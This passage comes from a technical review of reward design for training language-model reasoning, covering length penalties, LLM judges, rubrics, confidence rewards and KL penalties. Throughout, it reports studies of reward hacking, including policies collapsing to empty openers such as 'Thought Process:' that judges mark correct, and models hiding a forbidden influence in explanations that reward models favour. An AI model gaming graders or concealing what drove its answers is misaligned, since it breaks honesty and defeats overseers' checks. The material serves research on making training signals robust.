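Li and colleagues use two further rules to protect good answers. They drop groups in which every response gets the maximum reward, because length alone would determine those updates. They also run a short trial to choose α, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps an advantage of at least zero. With α = 1, responses became much shorter, but accuracy gains were limited.

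On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GR³ reached 60.1% on AIME 2024 with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. Four published models trained for shorter reasoning scored between 47.9% and 51.7%, all below the original model's 52.4%, although their training also differed in other ways. In code generation with the 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored slightly lower than GRPO, with 41.6% against 42.4% on one benchmark and 70.9% against 71.1% on another, but used far fewer tokens.

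Li and colleagues suggest that shorter rationales improve accuracy because the reward falls on fewer tokens, so more of it reaches the steps that matter. This is plausible, but they do not test it separately. Shorter rationales may also improve accuracy because more responses finish within the window, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

GR³ can also counteract an unintended reward for length. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for conversation with a learned reward model that tended to prefer long answers. Under GRPO, its average response on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With GR³, the score rose to 92.8 and the average length was 1,178 tokens. The extra length harmed a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. GRPO lowered its score on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1.

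Even a multiplicative penalty can favor a shorter, less accurate method. Suppose a careful method has the group's average length and is right 95% of the time, while a shortcut is half as long and right 85% of the time. At α = 0.33, the careful method earns an average reward of 0.71 and the shortcut earns 0.73. As the policy adopts the shortcut, the group's average length falls, the careful method becomes longer relative to that average, and the shortcut's advantage grows. The mathematics results suggest that such shortcuts were rare in those tasks or not much shorter than careful methods. The policy may be more likely to adopt them in tasks where a quick look usually gives the right answer, such as proofreading a long document.

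A length penalty could also make rationales less useful for checking a model. It penalizes a sentence that discloses a doubtful assumption as much as a redundant calculation of the same length, and the disclosure may do less to help the model reach the answer. But a shorter rationale could make an important admission easier to notice, because there is less filler around it. Li and colleagues report accuracy and token counts, which don't show which effect is stronger. They do advise watching for excessive shortening in safety-critical uses, where people need the full reasoning to verify an answer.

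## Grading by a language model or by the model's own confidence

A program can check whether two numbers match or a tag is missing, but not whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound. For questions like this, trainers usually have another language model grade the response. Another method takes less compute because it uses no grader. It rewards the policy for being confident, or for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question. Both methods can give high rewards to text that contains no reasoning.

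### What a judge reads

A reference-based judge receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and returns yes or no. It is usually instructed to compare only the final answers, and with some prompts it sees only the last step of the response. The quality of the rationale is not rewarded directly, so this amounts to an outcome reward with a more flexible checker.

A rubric judge receives a list of criteria, such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy", and decides which ones the response meets. It can reward reasoning, but only the parts that the criteria cover.

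A preference reward model returns a single number. People compare pairs of responses, and training fits the number r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model scores the whole rationale, but its score reflects everything that made people prefer one text to another, including tone and formatting. If an AI makes the comparisons instead, the reward also reflects that AI's blind spots, as the survey by Wang and colleagues points out.

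All three kinds of grader read only text. None can observe how the policy arrived at its answer.

### Empty openers marked as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in reference-based judges when one of their training runs collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model surged despite a KL penalty. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of all the responses correct.

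The researchers then submitted ten such strings as answers to questions from five test sets. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, and openers such as "Solution" in several languages. None of them answers a question, so every "yes" is a false positive. The table shows false-positive rates in percent.

| Judge | Average over all strings and sets | Worst case | "Thought process:" on MATH |
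|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 24.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 23.8 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 10.8 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.3 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

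Earlier projects had trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically for this kind of grading. General-Verifier looks safe on most strings, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems, a failure hidden by the average.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the flaw in the judge used in the collapsed run. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders better than Qwen2.5-7B did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it was also about five times as likely to accept an empty string. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced agreement with human graders against resistance to such strings. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rarely accepted the strings, but its verdicts on real responses were nearly useless.

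Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, so the response hardly matters. They tested this by leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. These results are decent evidence for the explanation, and leaving out the question is an easy fix for mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers to such questions are equivalent.

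Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts had inconsistent effects. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on a set of general questions but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

A trainer could also reject the known strings, but there are too many similar ones. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones close in meaning to the originals. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K problems.

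### Training a judge on empty openers

Zhao and colleagues propose fixing the judge by adding to its training data. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 responses labelled "yes" or "no". They took 20,000 of the same questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average." They labelled these sentences "no", checked that none matched the ten test strings, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter model on the combined data.

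The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, almost never accepted an empty string. The smaller one's agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, so it had not just become stricter with all answers.

Most of the improvement in the average rate seems to have come from the ordinary training data. Without any training as a judge, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the strings 12.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Multi-sub RM and 0.1% for Master-RM-7B, although the untrained model also had a different prompt. The added negatives mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Training will push a policy toward the worst case, so that rate is probably the better measure of the repair.

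The negative examples cover only the beginnings of rationales. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases typical of later reasoning, such as those announcing a check or a change of approach, might fool judges too. Testing fixed strings also does not show how well the repaired judge would withstand a policy optimising against it.

### Which empty string a policy will find

A judge's false-positive rates do not determine what happens in training, because a policy can only be rewarded for text that it writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. For each kind of empty response they compute its exposure,

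exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that are of this kind, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded empty responses per step. With 256 responses per step, a lone "{" that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. A colon that always passes, but appears once in a thousand responses, has an exposure of about 0.26.

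They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO and seven judges, on mathematics problems where a hidden checker had the right answers. The policy almost never wrote empty responses on its own (19 in about 175,000 samples), so they briefly fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds of empty response before the reinforcement learning. They varied the amount of each kind independently of how easily it fooled the judges.

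Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest frequency in only 2. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 spread. In all six further runs with just two kinds planted, at under 4% of the fine-tuning data, the kind with the higher exposure again spread first.

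Here too, a judge's accuracy on real answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and graded more accurately (0.979 against 0.933). On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time, and none on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. This is because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are accepted. If a judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.54. On a hard problem, an accepted "{" is often the only rewarded response in its group, so the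 update reinforces it strongly. This is a practical problem because trainers reserve language-model judges for difficult, open-ended questions.

Blocking a single string does not help for long. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of empty response, and another kind took over each time. In six runs, five of them without a block, a second kind of empty response spread after the first. In all six, the judge accepted the second kind more often than the first.

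These runs used a small policy and needed planted responses. The control runs, which had none, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues saw a collapse without planting, perhaps because their untuned base model was more likely to write bare openers. Some judges have become much harder to fool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 test strings. xVerify, a specialised verifier with only half a billion parameters, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

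### Rubrics

A reference-based judge needs a reference answer that settles the question. Rubrics suit questions where a good response has many parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, based on a reference answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

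where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes, called pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9. In an alternative version, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows results for one set of medical conversations, scored against rubrics written by physicians.

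| Training method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9 |

All three rubric rows use the overall rating. Grading with a rubric works much better than asking a judge for a bare rating. But a rubric written without the reference answer scores about the same as giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric, so much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. The test also uses rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative improvement over bare ratings was smaller, about 7%.

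Gunjal and colleagues also tried a short list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, for every question. It did worse, and they found that it missed what each question required. Generic criteria are also easy to satisfy with very little text, unlike a specific one such as "Mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy."

The weighted sum can also reward empty responses. Pitfalls are phrased positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so a response that makes no claims gets credit for all of them. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, two important ones, one optional one and two pitfalls, for a total weight of 5.5. An empty response scores 1.8/5.5, or 0.33. An attempt that gets one important point right but falls into both pitfalls scores 0.7/5.5, or 0.13. On questions that the policy usually gets wrong, an empty response may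 score higher than an attempt. A trainer could prevent this by withholding the pitfall credit from any response that meets no essential criterion. The problem is an inference from the formula, and Gunjal and colleagues do not report it.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes later work that combines them with answer checks. One study used right-or-wrong rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and did better than with either alone. Another penalised spurious reasoning steps in mathematics that an answer check would have missed. Such a penalty might reduce fabricated derivations, but it doesn't reward good steps, and a rationale with no steps avoids it. Preventing vacuous text therefore takes a criterion that requires specific content.

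### Demanding specific criticism

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, discussed earlier for its repeated critiques, gives more direct evidence that specific demands reduce empty text. Its policy is a judge that picks the better of two responses, so it can easily pick correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so in 44%.

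The researchers first tested ways to score critiques automatically on 49 examples that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct verdict 73% of the time when asked whether a critique was right. It did better when it compared the critique with a human one, and the most accurate version of this comparison, at 94%, was recall, the measure that led the policy to write too many critiques. The 49 critiques came from models that had not trained against recall, so the test could not show how easily padding would raise it.

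The final reward was

−1 if the format is invalid

0 if the judge picks the wrong response

1 + λ · R_process if it picks the right one

where R_process is 1 if the F1 similarity to the human critique exceeds 0.5, and λ is at most 1. The second line is a veto, since a judge that picks the wrong response gets no credit for its critique. The veto did not prevent the repetition described earlier, because a judge can pick correctly and repeat itself. That took the instruction to check for repeated arguments.

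*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that its method produced critiques with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 when only correct picks were rewarded. Words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" became less common. Word counts are a rough measure, but the critiques shifted away from words that fit almost any response and towards more specific ones.

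The 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose less, averaging 61.6% over seven benchmarks without the critique reward and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) Without the veto, the average was 62.8%, and the critique reward stopped rising or fell late in training.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples had human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the critique reward for the rest. This model stayed accurate when the researchers kept retraining it on fresh critiques, but when frozen it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. RORA would probably also need retraining to stay accurate if a trainer used it as a reward.

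### Explanations that please a reward model

A preference reward model can favour explanations that leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, but told it not to use that solution. In a second task, they told the model to avoid stereotypes when choosing "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone's occupation.

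They tested whether the model used the forbidden information by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word, and comparing the answers. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the real solution in the prompt, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

Among correct answers, the reward models gave higher scores to those that concealed using the book than to those that admitted it. A reward model that reads only the text cannot distinguish a model that secretly used the book from one that solved the problem, so it can penalise using the book only when the model admits it.

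When the researchers sampled 16 responses to each algebra problem and kept the one that a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the gain was legitimate, because selection also helped when the solution was missing from the book. For the pronouns, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

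As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. They run the policy a second time without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, they append a one-sentence admission of the violation to the original response, and the reward model scores the two together. In a stricter version, they add the admission only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the second answer was not.

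They used the scores to pick the best and worst of ten responses, then trained the policy to prefer the best using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning loop. The table shows the percentage of explanations that concealed an influence on the answer. "Majority" means the most common answer in 16 samples.

| Scores used for training | Algebra, single answer | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority |
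|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B, admission after any change | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 27B, stricter version | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B, admission after any change | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 8B, stricter version | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

The remedy works well on the pronoun task but has little effect on the algebra task. An algebra answer can change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the book, which probably makes the signal noisier. The harm also depends on the reward model, because training on the 8-billion-parameter model's scores reduced concealment in the pronoun task even without the remedy.

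The method requires the trainer to know in advance which part of the prompt might have a forbidden influence and to be able to remove it cleanly, but for most training data nobody knows which part that is. It also targets unfaithful rationales rather than degenerate ones, and the explanations that conceal the influence here read like ordinary solutions.

### Confidence as the reward

A trainer with no judge can reward the policy for being sure of what it writes. At each token, the policy assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and confidence measures how concentrated these probabilities are. The simplest measure is entropy,

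H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

which is 0 when one token has all the probability. A low-entropy reward pays −H at each token, as a sum or an average over the response. Self-certainty is a related measure,

self-certainty = −(1/|V|) Σⱼ log(|V| · pⱼ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. It is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the policy's own, and trainers average it over the response.

The two behave differently once the policy is nearly sure. The table uses a vocabulary of just four tokens.

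| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and three of 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97 and three of 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.9997 and three of 0.0001 | 0.003 | 5.52 |

The entropy reward gains only 0.16 between the last two rows because entropy can't fall below zero. Self-certainty gains 3.44 and has no upper limit, so it keeps rewarding the policy for making very unlikely alternatives even less likely.

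Neither formula measures whether the text is true or makes progress toward an answer. Stock phrases score well because they were common in the policy's training data, and repetition scores well because each copy makes the next more predictable. Suppose a derivation has 100 tokens at the first row's level of confidence, and the policy adds a 300-token loop at the third row's level. Average self-certainty rises from 0.43 to 4.25 and average entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.24, so both rewards improve even though the loop adds nothing to the derivation.

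Summing the entropy instead of averaging it removes the gain from looping, since every extra token lowers the total. Looping takes it from −94 to −95. But the policy then scores highest by writing as few uncertain tokens as possible, and a two-word opener lowers the total far less than a derivation does. Choosing between a sum and an average had a similar effect for step scores.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who tested judges) tested Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO and a small KL penalty, sampling seven responses per problem. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers, and separately with a reward for matching the most common of its seven answers. The table shows percent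 accuracy. The last two columns are coding benchmarks, which none of these runs trained on.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty works almost as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and clearly better on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer to code to rewarding the whole response instead of only its end. Intuitor also made the 3-billion-parameter model's responses considerably longer than the other rewards did. The extra length did not improve accuracy on mathematics, so some of it may be padding, but the coding results suggest that the rationales had not become empty.

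Results for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B seem to contradict the arithmetic above. Before training, the model produced repetitive, garbled text and scored 9.0% on MATH-500. After training on self-certainty, it wrote coherent reasoning and scored 53.0%. The formula shows which text would get the highest reward, but GRPO only compares responses that the policy samples, and early in training a fluent solution can easily be more predictable than garbled text. A pass through the 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates, and an Intuitor run on coding problems lasted 50, so these early gains are little evidence of what long training would do.

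Rewarding the policy's own confidence is riskier in the long run than using a fixed judge, because the policy is also the grader. An update that makes a phrase more likely also makes the policy more confident the next time it writes that phrase, which raises the phrase's reward. The policy can also exploit a fixed judge's errors, but those errors don't change during training.

### Agreement as the reward

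Rewarding the most common answer avoids some of these problems, because the reward does not depend on how predictable the text is. In the table above, it did as well as rewarding the true answers on MATH-500. It works whenever the policy gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, even if the policy is right less than half the time.

When the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces it. Suppose seven responses contain the wrong answer 18 three times, the right answer 24 twice, and two other answers once each. The three 18s get a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +1.15. The other four, including both correct ones, get an advantage of about −0.87. Training makes 18 more common and so more likely to win the next vote. Once all seven responses agree, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty pulls the policy back.

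A stricter rule would give a reward only when more than half of the responses agree. In this example no response would get a reward, so the policy would not change. The rule keeps the policy from being trained toward a wrong answer when its responses are split, but not when most of them agree on the same wrong answer.

Agreement also ignores the rationale. A policy that wrote the same number for every question, with no reasoning, would earn the full reward each time. A policy is unlikely to jump to that behaviour, but it could drift there if favouring common answers on some questions made those answers more common on others. The training reward would look perfect throughout, because detecting the failure requires some true answers for comparison. The 800 answers that stabilised the process reward model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments might have a similar effect here, though that is untested.

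## Combining rewards and limiting how far they can be pushed

Most trainers who score a rationale also score the answer, then combine the two scores into one reward. How they combine them determines which empty rationales still get a high reward. Even a good rule leaves some exploits open, so trainers also limit how far the policy can pursue them, for example with a KL penalty or several graders.

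### Sums, products, thresholds and gates

Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S be a rationale score between 0 and 1. Four common rules are

weighted sum: C + w · S

product: C · S

threshold: C + w if S is at least t, otherwise C

gate: C + w · C · S

where w is the weight of the rationale score. The table applies them to five invented responses, with w = 0.5 and t = 0.7. The scorer in this example overrates fluent filler.

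| Response | S | Sum | Product | Threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Right answer, terse but sound reasoning | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Lucky guess, fluent filler | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Wrong answer, serious attempt | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, fluent filler | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

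The sum rewards filler that ends in a wrong answer, and rewards it more than a serious attempt that failed. The threshold does the same because the filler's score reaches t, although raising the score above t adds no further reward. The product and the gate give no reward for wrong answers. Unlike the gate, the product removes most of the terse solution's reward, which is a large penalty if the scorer is mistaken.

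Under all four rules, the lucky guess with filler earns at least as much reward as the sound solution. No combination rule can fix this, because its only inputs are C and S, and S is wrong.

Adding more scores to a sum helps only if the same empty text does not satisfy all of them. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write web pages. In one run, they rewarded only code that satisfied a compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. The model learned to write a minimal skeleton padded with repeated and placeholder tokens. About 74% of its programs compiled, but these skeleton pages were blank. Quality improved again when they added a language-model judge that read the code.

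*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure. When the researchers combined an accuracy reward with a score for being shorter than the other responses in the group, the model left its reasoning block empty and guessed. Adding two such scores gives an empty block the full score for length whether or not the guess is right.

### A small weight on a hard question

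When rewards are added together, the usual precaution is to keep w small. Yang and colleagues recommend a rationale score that is bounded, stable, correlated with success and outweighed by the outcome reward. In their mathematics runs, the weight was 3.0 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the step scores. They argue that training then still makes a failed response less likely, however well its steps scored.

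This is true of the ranking of total rewards, but it can fail in the update. Suppose a trainer samples eight answers to a hard question and all eight are wrong. One of them earns a style bonus of 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the stylish answer has an advantage of

(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 ≈ 2.65

If the bonus had been 1.0, the advantage would still be 2.65, because the size of the bonus cancels, just as the strength of a length penalty does. When one of K responses gets a bonus and the rest get nothing, its advantage is √(K − 1). (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 2.47 here.) A single correct answer among eight would also get 2.65, so the update reinforces a wrong answer with a pleasing style as strongly as it would reinforce a rare correct one.

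The small weight on the style reward is effective when at least one answer in a group is correct. If the rewards are 1, 0.1 and six zeros, the advantages are 2.63, −0.11 and −0.42, so the stylish wrong answer becomes less likely. But a policy that solves a question 5% of the time gets no correct answer in about 66% of its groups of eight.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) points out the same cancellation in groups where every response gives the same answer. The extreme case is a group of two, where *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a small gap has the same effect as a large one. BoT-GRPO normalises over tokens instead of whole responses, but its step weight should also cancel when every answer is wrong and the format is the same.

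One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The stylish answer then has an advantage of 0.0875, compared with 0.875 for a single correct answer, so the weight has its intended effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on ordinary answers. The change improved both quality and variety when the reward came from a noisy preference model, but made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, nothing opposes the style bonus, so the policy still drifts in the same direction, though more slowly.

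Another option is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes. This preserves information about which rewards each response earned. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that when the trainer adds the rewards first, two responses with the same total get the same advantage. However, separate normalisation cancels any weight built into the style reward in every group, including those with correct answers. The trainer has to apply the weight after normalising, where a weight of 0.1 would reduce the 2.65 to 0.265.

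Extra rewards can also penalize correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a style bonus adds 0.3. Of eight responses, six are correct and earn the bonus, one is correct but earns no bonus, and one is wrong and earns 0. The mean reward is 1.1, so the correct answer without the bonus gets a normalized advantage of −0.23 and becomes less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that such cases exist for summed rewards. A gate would not prevent this case, because all eight responses would get the same rewards as they do under the sum.

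### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

A gate removes the style signal from the group of eight wrong answers, because they all get 0 and so every advantage is 0. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers are correct. This is zero when k is 0 or G.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from those questions, even from an attempt that was right up to its last line. The gate also does little to improve the reasoning behind a rare success. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 whether its rationale scores 0 or 1, because the bonus only distinguishes correct answers from one another. A correct guess with empty reasoning therefore gets the same reinforcement as a real solution. The product has the same weakness.

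The rationale score has far more influence on easy questions, because it determines the entire update when all eight answers are correct. A policy can therefore exploit a flaw in the scorer most easily on these questions.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, tested a gate on programming problems. Their reward is

reward = F + C + C · S

where F is 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, C is 1 only if the program passes every test, and S is a reward model's score for the reasoning. The format term sits outside the gate, so a format difference among wrong answers still gets the full effect of the normalisation, at least until every response has the right format.

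To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems. The same model then wrote an improved version and a deliberately worsened one by changing the reasoning's facts, logical rigour or coherence. One improvement was to remove redundant steps. The 7-billion-parameter reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with eight sampled responses per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows percent accuracy on some of the benchmarks and the average over all nine.

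| Benchmark | Before training | Tests and format only | With gated reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| MBPP | 83.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Average of all nine | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

The reasoning score adds 2.5 points on average, with the largest gains on the easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems. Based on the percentages, these sets appear to have about 41 and 53 problems, so the gains would be four and three problems. Results on the hard problems did not improve, which is expected if the gate seldom opens on them, but there are too few hard problems to be sure. On mathematics, the same reward model raised the average over three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. The MATH-500 score stayed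 at 83.0%, and the gain on AIME 2024 was two questions out of 30.

To show what the gate prevents, Fan and colleagues loosened it by multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. A program that fails one test in ten then keeps 90% of its reasoning reward. Over the first 500 training steps, this version consistently did worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict gate. They think this happened because the policy exploited unreliable scores for the reasoning behind faulty programs. The normalisation may have contributed, since a looser gate lets the reasoning score count again in groups where every program fails.

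The reward model was weak on the test closest to its job. Fan and colleagues built a set of 187 pairs, each with a sound and a flawed piece of reasoning about the same programming problem. The model picked the sound one 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A gate limits the damage such a scorer can do, but the result is little evidence of how good the rewarded reasoning was. To judge that, Fan and colleagues read outputs by hand and found the reasoning more thorough with the gated score.

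Gwak and Ritter used a gate that didn't require true answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 contest problems, rewarded agreement with the most common answer, and added a small bonus that only responses with that answer could receive. One version of the bonus was based on self-certainty, and the other was a product of two scores that favoured rationales whose entropy varied widely overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. The bonus could change a reward by at most 0.05. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was about two points higher with either version than with agreement alone. The runs lasted only two passes through the problems, which is too short to show much about exploitation.

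They also used the scores offline, as weights on a fixed collection of correct solutions that the model learned to imitate. Weighting by the product score improved the average by 1.93 points over equal weights (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.44). The model does not write new text for the scorer during this kind of training, so it cannot learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes through trial and error, though it can still learn from any overrated solutions already in the collection.

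### What a KL penalty can and cannot stop

The KL penalty discourages text that the reference model would almost never write, such as gibberish that a grader wrongly scores highly, which helps keep the output readable. It is less effective against an exploit that the reference model already produces occasionally.

A standard result shows how much less. Suppose a kind of empty rationale makes up a share p of the reference model's output and earns Δ more reward than everything else. If training fully maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, then

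new odds of the exploit = p / (1 − p) · exp(Δ / β)

When p = 0.1% and β = 0.02, an exploit that earns an extra 0.1 grows to a share of about 13%, and one that earns an extra 0.2 grows to about 96%. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not how fast, so an exploit that spreads over thousands of small updates is penalized no more than one that takes over at once. Slow growth also makes the exploit easier to overlook.

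Group normalisation weakens the penalty further, because GRPO usually keeps the penalty outside the normalised advantage. In the example with eight wrong answers, dividing by 0.033 multiplies the style bonus by about 30 and leaves the penalty unchanged.

The penalty can also make rationales less honest. In *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained models on programming problems that they could almost never solve. The prompt described three loopholes in the test environment and asked the model not to use them, but the reward depended only on passing the tests and on the format of the reasoning.

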